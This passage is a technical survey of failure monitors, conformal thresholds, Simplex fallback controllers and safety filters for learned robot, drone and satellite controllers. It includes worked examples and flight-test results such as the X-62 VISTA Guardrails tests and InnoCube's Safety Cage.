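The chair results come from only ten failed and ten successful runs, so full Sentinel's true detection rate could be as low as 72% and its false alarm rate as high as 40%. The FIPER averages cover three simulated and two real tasks that differ widely, with false alarms in 7% of good runs with the chair but 56% with the T-shaped block. The figures in the fifth row are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best on these same tasks.

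Römer and colleagues also ran Sentinel's consistency test on the five tasks. It detected 52% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of good runs. FIPER detected far more failures but raised about twice as many false alarms. When they changed FIPER to raise an alarm if either score was high, it detected every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of good runs.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

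Both monitors can set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits the false alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Suppose engineers record 50 successful runs and note the highest score in each. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 recorded scores, a false alarm occurs only when the new run ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

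To limit false alarms to a rate δ with M calibration runs, engineers rank the runs' scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score with rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For M = 50 and δ = 5%, this is the 49th score, the second-highest. A 5% limit takes at least 19 runs. Only 10 were available for the chair, so the formula gives rank 11, which doesn't exist. The lowest limit 10 runs can support is 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

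The 3.9% false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that engineers might have recorded, whereas a robot in the field keeps the threshold from one set. That robot's actual false alarm rate has a one-in-20 chance of being above 9.1%, by the same calculation that gave a bound of 9.1% for one failure in 50 trials.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the scores of successful runs are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 falsely flags 5% of these runs. If different lighting at a new site raises the mean to 12, the same threshold falsely flags 26%, even if the policy works as well as before.

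The stricter FIPER threshold, which is set by conformal calibration, shows this effect. Averaged over permitted false alarm rates from 1 to 10% (mean 5.5%), the actual rate was 16%. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to test conditions that differed from the calibration runs. They also used the same runs to train the unusual-input score and to set its threshold, which can make the threshold too low because the score is smallest on its training data.

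FIPER's more sensitive threshold has no such guarantee. It sets a separate limit for each moment, based on the mean and standard deviation of the calibration scores at that moment. If a run includes 50 checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. FIPER's rate is much lower because real scores change gradually and it requires two of them to be high to raise an alarm. Still, a 5% limit at each moment is much weaker than a 5% limit for the whole run.

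Neither type of threshold guarantees that the monitor will detect a failure, because the calibration runs are all successful and don't show how high the scores will be when the policy fails.

### Monitors for larger policies

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor for vision-language-action models that reads the policy's hidden state, the numbers it computes just before its output. A small network trained on successful and failed runs uses these numbers to estimate the risk of failure, and conformal calibration sets the threshold for raising an alarm. This avoids generating hundreds of extra action sequences, but someone has to collect failed runs first.

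Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested this approach on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and other changes. They also built a version trained and calibrated on runs that included deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table and reworded instructions. They compared the monitors by F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. With the π0 policy, the original method scored 0.41 and the new version 0.54, but predicting failure every time scored 0.73.

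That comparison is harsh on the monitor, because F1 gives no credit for staying silent during a good run and the figures average over very strict and very loose thresholds. The score of 0.73 for constant alarms also implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. Still, a monitor with an F1 of 0.41 misses many failures or raises many false alarms, and on the real robot it did so under the kind of changes that make a monitor necessary. With the π0-FAST policy, the new version scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for constant alarms.

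Varying the calibration runs helps with changes that engineers can anticipate, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for a change that nobody thought to include. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes another monitor for these policies, with a threshold based on successful runs of known tasks. The researchers tested the monitor on unseen tasks, where the conformal guarantee doesn't apply either.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict a failure before the robot acts. They train one network to estimate the risk from the current image and another to predict how the robot's next actions will change the first network's internal summary of the scene. If the predicted summary looks like those from failed runs, the monitor raises an alarm before the robot executes the actions. Each training run needs only a label of success or failure. Nobody has to mark when the failure began, because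 the target risk in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Liu and colleagues also compared several monitors on simulated tasks with π0. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was close to 87% for FIPER, ReAP and both versions of SAFE. A monitor that only checked for unusual inputs did equally well, so this simple approach can work when failed runs look different from successful ones. The consistency test from Sentinel reached only 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

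FIPER and ReAP differed mainly in how early they detected failures. If a missed failure counts as detected at the end of the run, FIPER detected failures 52% of the way through the run on average, and ReAP 40%. With another policy, OpenVLA, FIPER was more accurate than ReAP (81% against 77%) but detected failures later, on average 81% of the way through the run against 33%. An earlier alarm is worth some loss of accuracy if the robot could break something and has a safe way to respond.

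These tests all involve robots that handle objects. Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work for navigation and walking too, if failure is clearly defined, such as not reaching a goal within a set time. Nobody has shown that it would work on a racing drone, which has to react within a fraction of a second.

### What fits on the machine

Sentinel's vision-language model ran in the cloud. Agia reports a mean response time of 14.0 seconds for GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o judged that the robot was failing from about 21 seconds of video on average. With the response time added, the alarm would come about 35 seconds after the start, 11 seconds past the time limit. Agia argues that a slow answer is acceptable for a robot that has merely stopped making progress. This is reasonable if the robot is standing still, but not if it is driving slowly towards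 a drop.

A robot without a connection cannot use this part of Sentinel. On the cloth-covering task, that leaves only the consistency test, which detected 12% of failures. A small vision-language model on the robot could replace the cloud model, but its accuracy would need separate tests, since even the large models gave very uneven results. GPT-4o raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs on the box task and 95% on the cloth task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised them in 65% and 16%, respectively. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

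Some robots can check their progress without a language model. A delivery robot can compare its current position with where it was a minute ago, and an arm can use a force sensor to check whether it is still holding an object. These checks cover fewer kinds of failure, but they run on board and engineers can test them exhaustively.

FIPER runs without a cloud connection, but its tests used a workstation with an RTX 4090. The FIPER paper warns that generating enough action sequences for the uncertainty score could be difficult on a mobile robot. At π0's best-case speed on a Jetson Thor, generating 32 action sequences one after another would take 1.7 seconds. Processing them together would be faster because they share the same camera images, but it would use memory and computing time that the policy also needs. The unusual-input score needs much less computation. Its two networks have a little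 over 30 million weights, about 1% as many as π0, and reuse the policy's own image processing.

The hidden-state monitor in *SAFE* should also add little computation, since the policy already computes the hidden state. Engineers have to measure any monitor's delay and set its threshold on the robot's own computer, using the final compressed policy.

### How many alarms are real

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it detects most failures. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 good runs, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

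The test results look better than this because about half of the test runs are failures. With 5,000 failures and 5,000 good runs, the same monitor would raise 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. As the policy becomes more reliable, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be real. At a failure rate of 1%, a monitor with FIPER's average results would be right in fewer than 3% of its alarms.

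An operator can dismiss a supervised robot's false alarm with a quick look at the camera, but a robot that nobody can check has to act on the alarm itself. If it stops at the first alarm and waits for help, it will complete an average of only about 17 runs before stopping, compared with about 100 before its first failure if it had no monitor. The monitor would still prevent most of the damage, but the robot would spend much of its time waiting for someone to come.

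The value of an alarm therefore depends on how much is lost by responding to it. Even if the response always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile only if responding loses less than 15% of what the failure would, because the robot has to respond 585 times to prevent 90 failures. Slowing down, taking another image or trying a grasp again easily meets this condition. Abandoning a mission meets it only if the likely alternative is something like losing the aircraft.

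Engineers can set a low alarm threshold for minor responses and a high one for disruptive responses. They can also require a second monitor to confirm the alarm before the robot does anything drastic. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, the two together would detect 81% of failures, and 77% of their joint alarms would be real. Two monitors that use the same camera will often be wrong at the same time, so a physical measurement such as force or motor temperature is a better second check than another network that processes the same images.

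The robot can count its alarms even though it can't tell which were false. In the example, there should be about three alarms in 50 runs. If there are 15, either the policy is failing more often or the conditions no longer match the calibration runs. It is safer for the robot to restrict itself to easier work than to raise the threshold until the alarms stop, because a higher threshold could make it treat real failures as normal. The robot should also save the sensor data from each alarm so that engineers can look for the cause when they next have access to it. One tool they can use is CUPID, a data-tracing method from the same dissertation as Sentinel.

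## Fallback controllers and safety filters

An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond with a safer action. Run-time assurance provides that action by putting trusted software between the policy and the motors. A fallback controller replaces the policy when danger is near, while a safety filter changes the policy's command just enough to keep the machine within its limits.

With either a fallback controller or a safety filter, engineers prove the safety of the trusted software instead of the learned policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof gets no harder as the policy grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the policy.

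### The Simplex design

The Simplex design has an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. In a learned system, the policy is the untrusted controller.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because a machine can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The rule therefore has to check whether the fallback controller could still recover. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call the set of states from which it could recover the "recoverable region". If the fallback is full braking at a deceleration a, a rover moving at speed v is in this region as long as the nearest obstacle is more than v²/(2a) away.

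One cycle works like this:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The switching software predicts the machine's state one step later if it executes that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the machine is still in a recoverable state.

A machine that starts in the recoverable region therefore never leaves it, whatever the policy proposes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same design for newer learned controllers and points out that the fallback controller doesn't have to be able to complete the mission.

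A real computer checks the rule only at intervals, so the machine must switch early enough to allow for the wait between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote a machine-checked proof of the Simplex design that includes this wait. In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other, and the fallback controller moves one of them sideways. If the drones must stay a distance D apart, each flies at up to V, the sideways acceleration is A and the checks are τ seconds apart, the fallback has to start while the gap is still

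D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

The square root is the time it takes to move sideways by D. For D = 10 metres, V = 10 metres a second and A = 5 metres a second squared, this time is 2 seconds. The drone would then have to start moving aside at 50 metres if the checks were continuous. Checking every 0.2 seconds raises the distance to 54 metres.

F-16 fighters have had a similar system since 2014, in which the untrusted controller is the human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on such designs, including ASTM's standard F3269.

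### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stays disabled after a switch to the fallback until a person re-enables it. If the robot is out of contact, it therefore can't use its learned policy for the rest of the mission after the policy's first serious mistake. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex instead retrains the policy while the fallback is in control, then returns control to the policy.

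During retraining, the policy keeps generating commands, but the motors don't execute them. An onboard simulation computes what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalizes commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region.

The condition for returning control to the learned policy is stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback. Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres a second, from which it can brake in 20 centimetres. When the rover is at full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 41 centimetres, which is the sum of the braking distance, a 20-centimetre safety distance and 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. The policy gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

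The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then ran the old and new policies from the same 1,000 starting points without a fallback. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the policy issued fewer unrecoverable commands than the old one, but its average score was slightly worse. Training and testing used the same 12 obstacles.

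Here again, nobody can test the new weights if the policy is retrained out of contact. The fallback still prevents collisions, but the new policy may drop cargo that the old one carried safely. Engineers could instead freeze the policy and keep the automatic handover. The policy might then repeat the same mistake at the same place, so they would also need to limit the number of handovers.

Phan and colleagues also found that a fallback can spoil a policy's initial training. They trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum, with a fallback that replaced every unrecoverable action. When the algorithm learned only from the replacements, it had no examples of actions to avoid, and the finished policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When it learned instead from the policy's own unrecoverable actions, each with a large penalty, the finished policies proposed none.

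### Black-box Simplex

For some machines, even the fallback is too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. In each cycle, an untrusted planner takes the policy's proposed command and adds commands that should bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain, such as parked or landed. A trusted checker then simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the machine executes the first command and stores the rest. If it is unsafe, or the checker runs out of time, the machine executes the next command from the last sequence that passed.

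Suppose a delivery policy proposes flying over a building. The planner must find a route from there to a landing place. If it can't, the drone follows its stored plan and lands on the near side of the building. The drone can also do this if the policy or the planner crashes, because the stored plan is already on board.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. With the networks alone, two collided. With a checker added, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

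The checker needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to simulate whole plans in time. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that rejects every new plan is perfectly safe, but with such a checker the drone would land soon after take-off.

| | Original Simplex | Neural Simplex | Black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before departure | Fallback and switching rule | Fallback and switching rule | Checker and a first safe plan |
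| Policy after a switch | Disabled until a person re-enables it | Retrained, then back in control | Back in control when a new plan passes |
| Extra software on board | Little | Simulator and training program | Planner and fast simulator |
| Main drawback out of contact | One switch ends the policy's work | Nobody tests the new weights | Slow or cautious checks can end the mission early |

### A safety filter for a drone approaching a wall

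A Simplex switch replaces the policy's whole command even if only part of it is dangerous, while a safety filter makes a smaller correction. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a safety margin that must never become negative.

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at v = 10 metres a second and can brake at a = 5 metres a second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 10 metres to stop. If its commands take effect after 0.2 seconds, it travels another 2 metres before it begins to slow, so it must send the brake command at least 12 metres from the wall.

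The filter allows for the delay by using the distance d that will remain when the command takes effect. At a steady 10 metres a second, this is 2 metres less than the current distance. The margin is the part of d that the drone doesn't need for stopping:

h = d − v²/(2a).

Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the wall, which is negative when the drone brakes. Since d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, the margin changes at the rate

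dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

The filter requires this rate to be at least −αh, where α is a positive constant. The margin can then shrink quickly while it is large, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Solving for u gives the condition on the command:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The table shows the highest acceleration that this condition allows at 10 metres a second with α = 1 per second.

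| Current distance | Distance when the command takes effect | Margin h | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 22 m | 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 16 m | 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
| 12 m | 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter makes the smallest correction it can: it keeps the policy's command if it meets the condition and otherwise uses the highest allowed value. At 16 metres, a command of +2 becomes −3, while a command of −4 goes through unchanged. In three dimensions with several limits, each limit adds one such condition, and the filter finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies them all. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a small computer can solve quickly. A wall ahead doesn't restrict sideways motion, so the policy can still steer around it.

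Full braking meets the condition whenever h is zero or more, so this filter always has a permitted command. With several limits, a permitted command may not exist, because avoiding one obstacle may require flying into another. The braking figure also has to be realistic. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 4 metres per second squared, a drone that starts braking 10 metres from the wall will hit it at about 4.5 metres per second.

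A safety filter does not help the policy finish its task. If the policy keeps commanding a drone to fly straight at a wall, the drone will hover in front of it until its battery runs low.

### Flight tests with a human pilot

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, March 2026) reports flight tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The flights took place in September 2024. The VISTA can fly under AI control, but a human pilot flew all 14 tests.

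Guardrails does not solve an optimisation problem. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. λ is almost zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, and the backup manoeuvre calls for 20 degrees a second the other way. At λ = 0.75, the aircraft receives a command of 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5 degrees a second, a slow roll away from the area.

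The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within both limits but bobbed up and down near the floor |
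| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew at the boundary, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew along the boundary |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them during a ten-minute test | The aircraft respected the geofence and the floor, with slight excesses in load |

The load exceeded the limit because Guardrails restricted the commanded load, and the aircraft's actual load briefly overshot the command. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the command limit a little lower or using a better model of the aircraft's response. Their model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee holds exactly only for that simplified aircraft. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology.

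The tests are good evidence that the filter can restrain a determined pilot, but weaker evidence that it could restrain a learned policy. A policy can send sharply different commands many times a second, which a human hand can't do. A pilot can also switch the filter off and take over, as the pilot did at the end of one test, but nobody can do that for a machine out of contact. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample of flights, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

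The researchers had earlier used the same approach on a quadrotor, again with a human pilot. It brought the drone from over 100 kilometres an hour to a stop before the drone crossed a geofence.

### Flight tests with a learned policy

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used a learned policy to control a quadrotor through a safety filter at a US Air Force laboratory. They had trained the policy in simulation to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it. The quadrotor reproduced the spacecraft's motion, with 1 metre in the room representing 65 metres in space. The filter limited speed and kept the spacecraft between 10 and 1,000 metres from its target. Its collision margin, √(2ad) minus the approach speed, is positive under the same conditions as the margin in the wall example.

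In the first flights, the policy and filter received only simulated positions, and the quadrotor followed the resulting path. The filter often slowed the spacecraft down, so it used less fuel but did not inspect every point. The researchers had trained the policy without the filter's limits.

Dunlap and colleagues then repeated some of the tests using the quadrotor's real position, measured by cameras. In one test, a conventional controller was set to steer towards a collision. The filter let the spacecraft come slightly closer than 10 metres, then held it near that distance. They suggest using a barrier function that allows for disturbances.

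In the test with the learned policy, the quadrotor drifted towards a laboratory wall, and a second filter had to stop it. The first filter calculated correctly, but its limits described the spacecraft's surroundings and did not include the wall. A delivery drone could crash in the same way if its engineers forgot to include power lines in its filter's limits.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which a policy that was still learning flew a small Crazyflie drone through an artificial canyon. The canyon steadily narrowed, so air from the rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed the drone more and more. Before each command, the safety software calculated every position the drone could reach over the next few steps. If any of them touched a wall, or if the drone might be unable to return to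 its current state, a conventional controller's command replaced the policy's.

The range of reachable positions depends on how strong the disturbances could be. A fixed worst-case limit would have blocked many harmless commands, so the software used recent flight data to set limits at the average disturbance plus or minus three standard deviations. Hadjiloizou and colleagues report that this gave the policy more freedom without making the drone less safe. But even if disturbances follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside those limits. The researchers also say that the method does not cover a sudden push by a person.

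*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another Crazyflie flight, in which a learned policy avoided two approaching obstacles. The policy was trained with safety limits, so the flight tests that training as much as it tests any protection added afterwards. Evidence for larger aircraft comes mostly from simulation. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned controller with a safety filter, but the design has not yet been tested on flight hardware. In orbit, the InnoCube satellite has a guard called the Safety Cage around its learned controller.

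### When the position estimate is wrong

A filter that receives a wrong position can approve a command that causes a crash. Suppose the drone overestimates its distance to the wall by 3 metres. If it starts braking at an estimated 12 metres, it is actually 9 metres away. It covers 2 metres before it begins to slow and hits the wall at about 5.5 metres a second. A filter on the Abu Dhabi racing drone would have had the same problem when the accelerometer saturated, because it would have used the same position estimate as the policy.

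Engineers can plan for the worst case if they know how large the error can be. If the position may be wrong by 3 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, the drone has to start braking at an estimated 17.3 metres instead of 12. The larger margin makes narrow spaces harder to fly through and does not protect against errors larger than the engineers assumed.

Designers can give the worst-case estimate to the policy instead of the filter. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two options in simulated city airspace with about 65 drones per run. A learned policy kept the drones at least 100 metres apart by slowing them down, speeding them up or holding their speed. The researchers then falsified the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres, in whichever direction made a dangerous encounter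 look safest.

Suppose two drones appear to be 190 metres apart, but each position could be wrong by 30 metres, so they might be only 130 metres apart. Zongo and Wei's action filter would check the policy's command against a barrier function at 130 metres and replace the command if necessary. Their observation filter would give the policy 130 metres as the distance and leave its command unchanged. The action filter made almost no difference, while the observation filter reduced near collisions by 90%.

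Zongo and Wei argue that the policy had learned from millions of encounters to react early and allow for other traffic, and that a hand-written rule that looks one second ahead overrides this skill. The result may not apply to every action filter. Theirs was sensitive to how the barrier function weighted closing speed, and the drones could only change speed along fixed routes, so the filter could not turn them aside. The observation filter also has no proof of safety, because it relies on the policy to respond sensibly to the corrected distance.

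A separate distance sensor may be the better solution for a single drone near a wall. A safety filter that uses a simple rangefinder can still brake the drone in time when the main position estimate is wrong, as long as the rangefinder doesn't fail at the same time.

### When the controllers work against each other

A machine can become unstable when it alternates between two controllers, even if each is stable on its own. Suppose two numbers (x, y) describe how far a machine is from its target. One controller changes them to (2y, 0) at each step, and the other changes them to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings the machine to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the machine starts at (0, 1) and alternates between them, starting with the first, the error doubles at each step, going to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0).

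The F-16's bobbing near its altitude floor was a mild effect of this kind. As the pilot pushed down and the backup manoeuvre pulled up, the blend between them kept changing. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

The gap between 41 and 81 centimetres in the rover example prevents rapid switching, because the rover has to move well away from the obstacle before the policy regains control. Phan and colleagues also describe a method that simulates the policy for several steps and returns control to it only if the fallback would not have to take over again during that time. Designers can avoid switching altogether by using a filter that changes the command gradually.

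Even a smooth filter can conflict with a controller that adapts. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a model of an unmanned aircraft. Their learned component compensates for differences between expected and actual motion, such as those caused by an inaccurate model of the aircraft. If the filter reduces a turn to keep the aircraft safe, the learned component can wrongly treat the weaker turn as such a difference and command a stronger turn, which the filter then has to correct too.

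One solution is to subtract the filter's correction from the expected motion, so that the correction no longer looks like an error. A frozen policy that adapts to the drone's responses, as RAPTOR does, could have a similar problem, so engineers should make sure its inputs include the command the motors actually received.

### Machines with no safe off state

The simplest fallback is to cut the power. That works for a slow wheeled robot on level ground, but a quadrotor drops and a two-legged robot falls over. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in a Mint article that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kilograms).

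A walking robot can't always stop in one step. In a standard simplified model, a robot with its centre of mass at height z, moving at speed v, comes to rest if it puts its foot a distance v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 90 centimetres, that distance is 30 centimetres at 1 metre a second, an easy step, but 91 centimetres at 3 metres a second, which may be farther than the leg can reach. A fast robot therefore needs a fallback controller that can take several steps, and such a controller is much harder to prove safe than a brake.

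The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to fall less dangerously. According to the company's founder, David Reger, the robot first tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This should keep most of the fall within a small area, whereas a robot that topples sideways can hit anyone within its own height. But Reger is describing his own product, and the article gives no test results. A controlled collapse may also need working motors, which a robot without power doesn't have.

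Dexmate, another robot maker, avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that also holds the heavy battery. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying the stability of humanoids and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback is usually a turn. Slagel and colleagues describe an aircraft whose learned controller may fly anywhere inside a circle. If the aircraft leaves the circle, the fallback turns it back before it can cross a larger one. At speed V and bank angle φ, the radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), or 41 metres at 20 metres a second and 45 degrees. The ring between the circles has to be somewhat wider than that, to allow for the time between checks and the time the aircraft takes to bank. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate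 circles until a person intervenes. If no link is available, the aircraft also need a plan for landing before they run out of fuel.

Many drones can hover, but only until the battery runs down, so they must soon fly home or land. The decision to fly home needs its own switching rule, based on battery charge instead of braking distance. A drone 3 kilometres from home that flies at 10 metres a second needs 300 seconds to return in still air, but 500 seconds against a headwind of 4 metres a second. It has to turn back while it still has enough charge for the slower flight and the landing.

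A drone that can work without a link shouldn't always return home when it loses the link, because it would then abandon its mission at every short dropout. Returning home also requires a reliable position, and jamming that cuts the link may disrupt satellite navigation. A drone that navigates by camera may still find its way, but one that no longer has a usable position may have to land where it is. It can land using a downward distance sensor and its motion sensors, although it will drift with the wind.

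Landing is a good last step for a stored plan because a drone on the ground can stay where it is without using power. But the ground below has to be clear, and an Amazon delivery drone has had an accident involving a contingency landing. If the route is known in advance, engineers can choose landing sites along it, store them on board, and let the policy continue only while the drone has enough charge to reach one of them.

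## Results from machines out of contact: satellites, a space-station robot and jammed drones

Engineers usually test a learned policy in the same room as the robot, but a satellite is within range of its ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and nobody can bring it back for repairs. Since 2025, several teams have tested learned software in orbit, and their papers report faults as well as successes.

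### InnoCube's learned attitude controller

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that controls the attitude, or the direction faced, of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. The policy uses three reaction wheels, which are small flywheels at right angles to one another. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite turns the other way.

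Once a second, the policy receives 39 numbers, including the error in the satellite's attitude, its rotation rates and the wheel speeds, and outputs a torque for each wheel. The onboard computer has a 40 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory. This is enough to run the network, which has only three layers of 64 neurons, like the one on the Abu Dhabi racing drone, and takes 38 milliseconds per decision.

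The team trained the policy entirely in simulation with domain randomization. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% on each axis, and also varied the sensor noise, which they had measured on a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber.

Shortly before launch, a fault turned up in the wheels. Below about 350 revolutions a minute (rpm), the satellite could not measure or control their speed accurately. The team therefore added a second network to keep the wheels turning at about 500 rpm. This network controlled the magnetorquers, electromagnets that turn the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Magnetorquers are so weak that this takes more than half an hour.

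A half-hour test was too long because the satellite could not at first run a stored list of commands. Operators had to send each one live, and no pass over the ground station lasted more than about 12 minutes. The team dropped the second network and tested only the wheel network. On 30 October 2025, it turned the satellite to within 1 degree of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The University of Würzburg, where the team works, called this a world first.

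The operators also tightened the requirements after launch, limiting the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees a second and its wheels to 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third. The policy had trained with wheels that could reach 16,400 rpm. In the October test, the software clipped the policy's commands to even stricter limits. The team then trained the policy for another billion simulated steps, about 32 years of satellite time, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees a second. All but one of the manoeuvres with published data used this retrained policy. By then the satellite could also run stored commands without supervision for up to 15 minutes.

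### The Safety Cage

A separate program called the Safety Cage runs alongside the policy and compares the satellite's telemetry with limits that the operators set. If a reading exceeds its limit, the program switches the policy off and sends no more commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. The policy stays off until an operator resets the system, as in the original Simplex design.

Doing nothing is a safe fallback for InnoCube because it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. The main danger is a fast spin, which could strain the flexible antennas and weaken the radio link. The limits on wheel speed help but are not enough. Based on the masses in the paper, a wheel that speeds up from rest to 700 rpm can spin the satellite about its long axis at roughly 24 degrees a second, so the Safety Cage also has to monitor the satellite's rotation.

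The Safety Cage never had to intervene in any experiment. This is encouraging for the policy, but the Safety Cage's ability to stop a misbehaving policy in orbit has not been demonstrated.

### Pointing accuracy in orbit and in simulation

Djebko and colleagues published data for 16 manoeuvres under the control of the learned policy. In all of them, the satellite settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds. Thirteen of the 16 belong to two longer experiments, which the team repeated in simulation and with InnoCube's classical controller:

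| | One turn repeated (7 manoeuvres) | Varied turns (6 manoeuvres) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in orbit: settled within 1° | 7 | 6 |
| Policy in orbit: average time to settle | 66 s | 87 s |
| Policy in simulation: settled within 1° | 7 | 6 |
| Policy in simulation: average time to settle | 34 s | 50 s |
| Classical controller in orbit: settled within 1° | 3 | 2 |
| Classical controller in orbit: tolerance it always met | 1.8° | 2.0° |

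The policy pointed the satellite about as accurately in orbit as in simulation. The largest error after settling was 0.91 degrees in orbit and 0.97 degrees in simulation. But the satellite took almost twice as long to settle in orbit, so the simulation would have been a poor guide for planning time-critical manoeuvres.

The comparison with the classical controller is limited evidence for learned control, because engineers had hand-tuned that controller for a mission whose strictest requirement was 17 degrees, which it easily met. Djebko and colleagues present the classical controller as a reference for the satellite's normal behaviour and do not claim that learned control beats a carefully tuned classical design.

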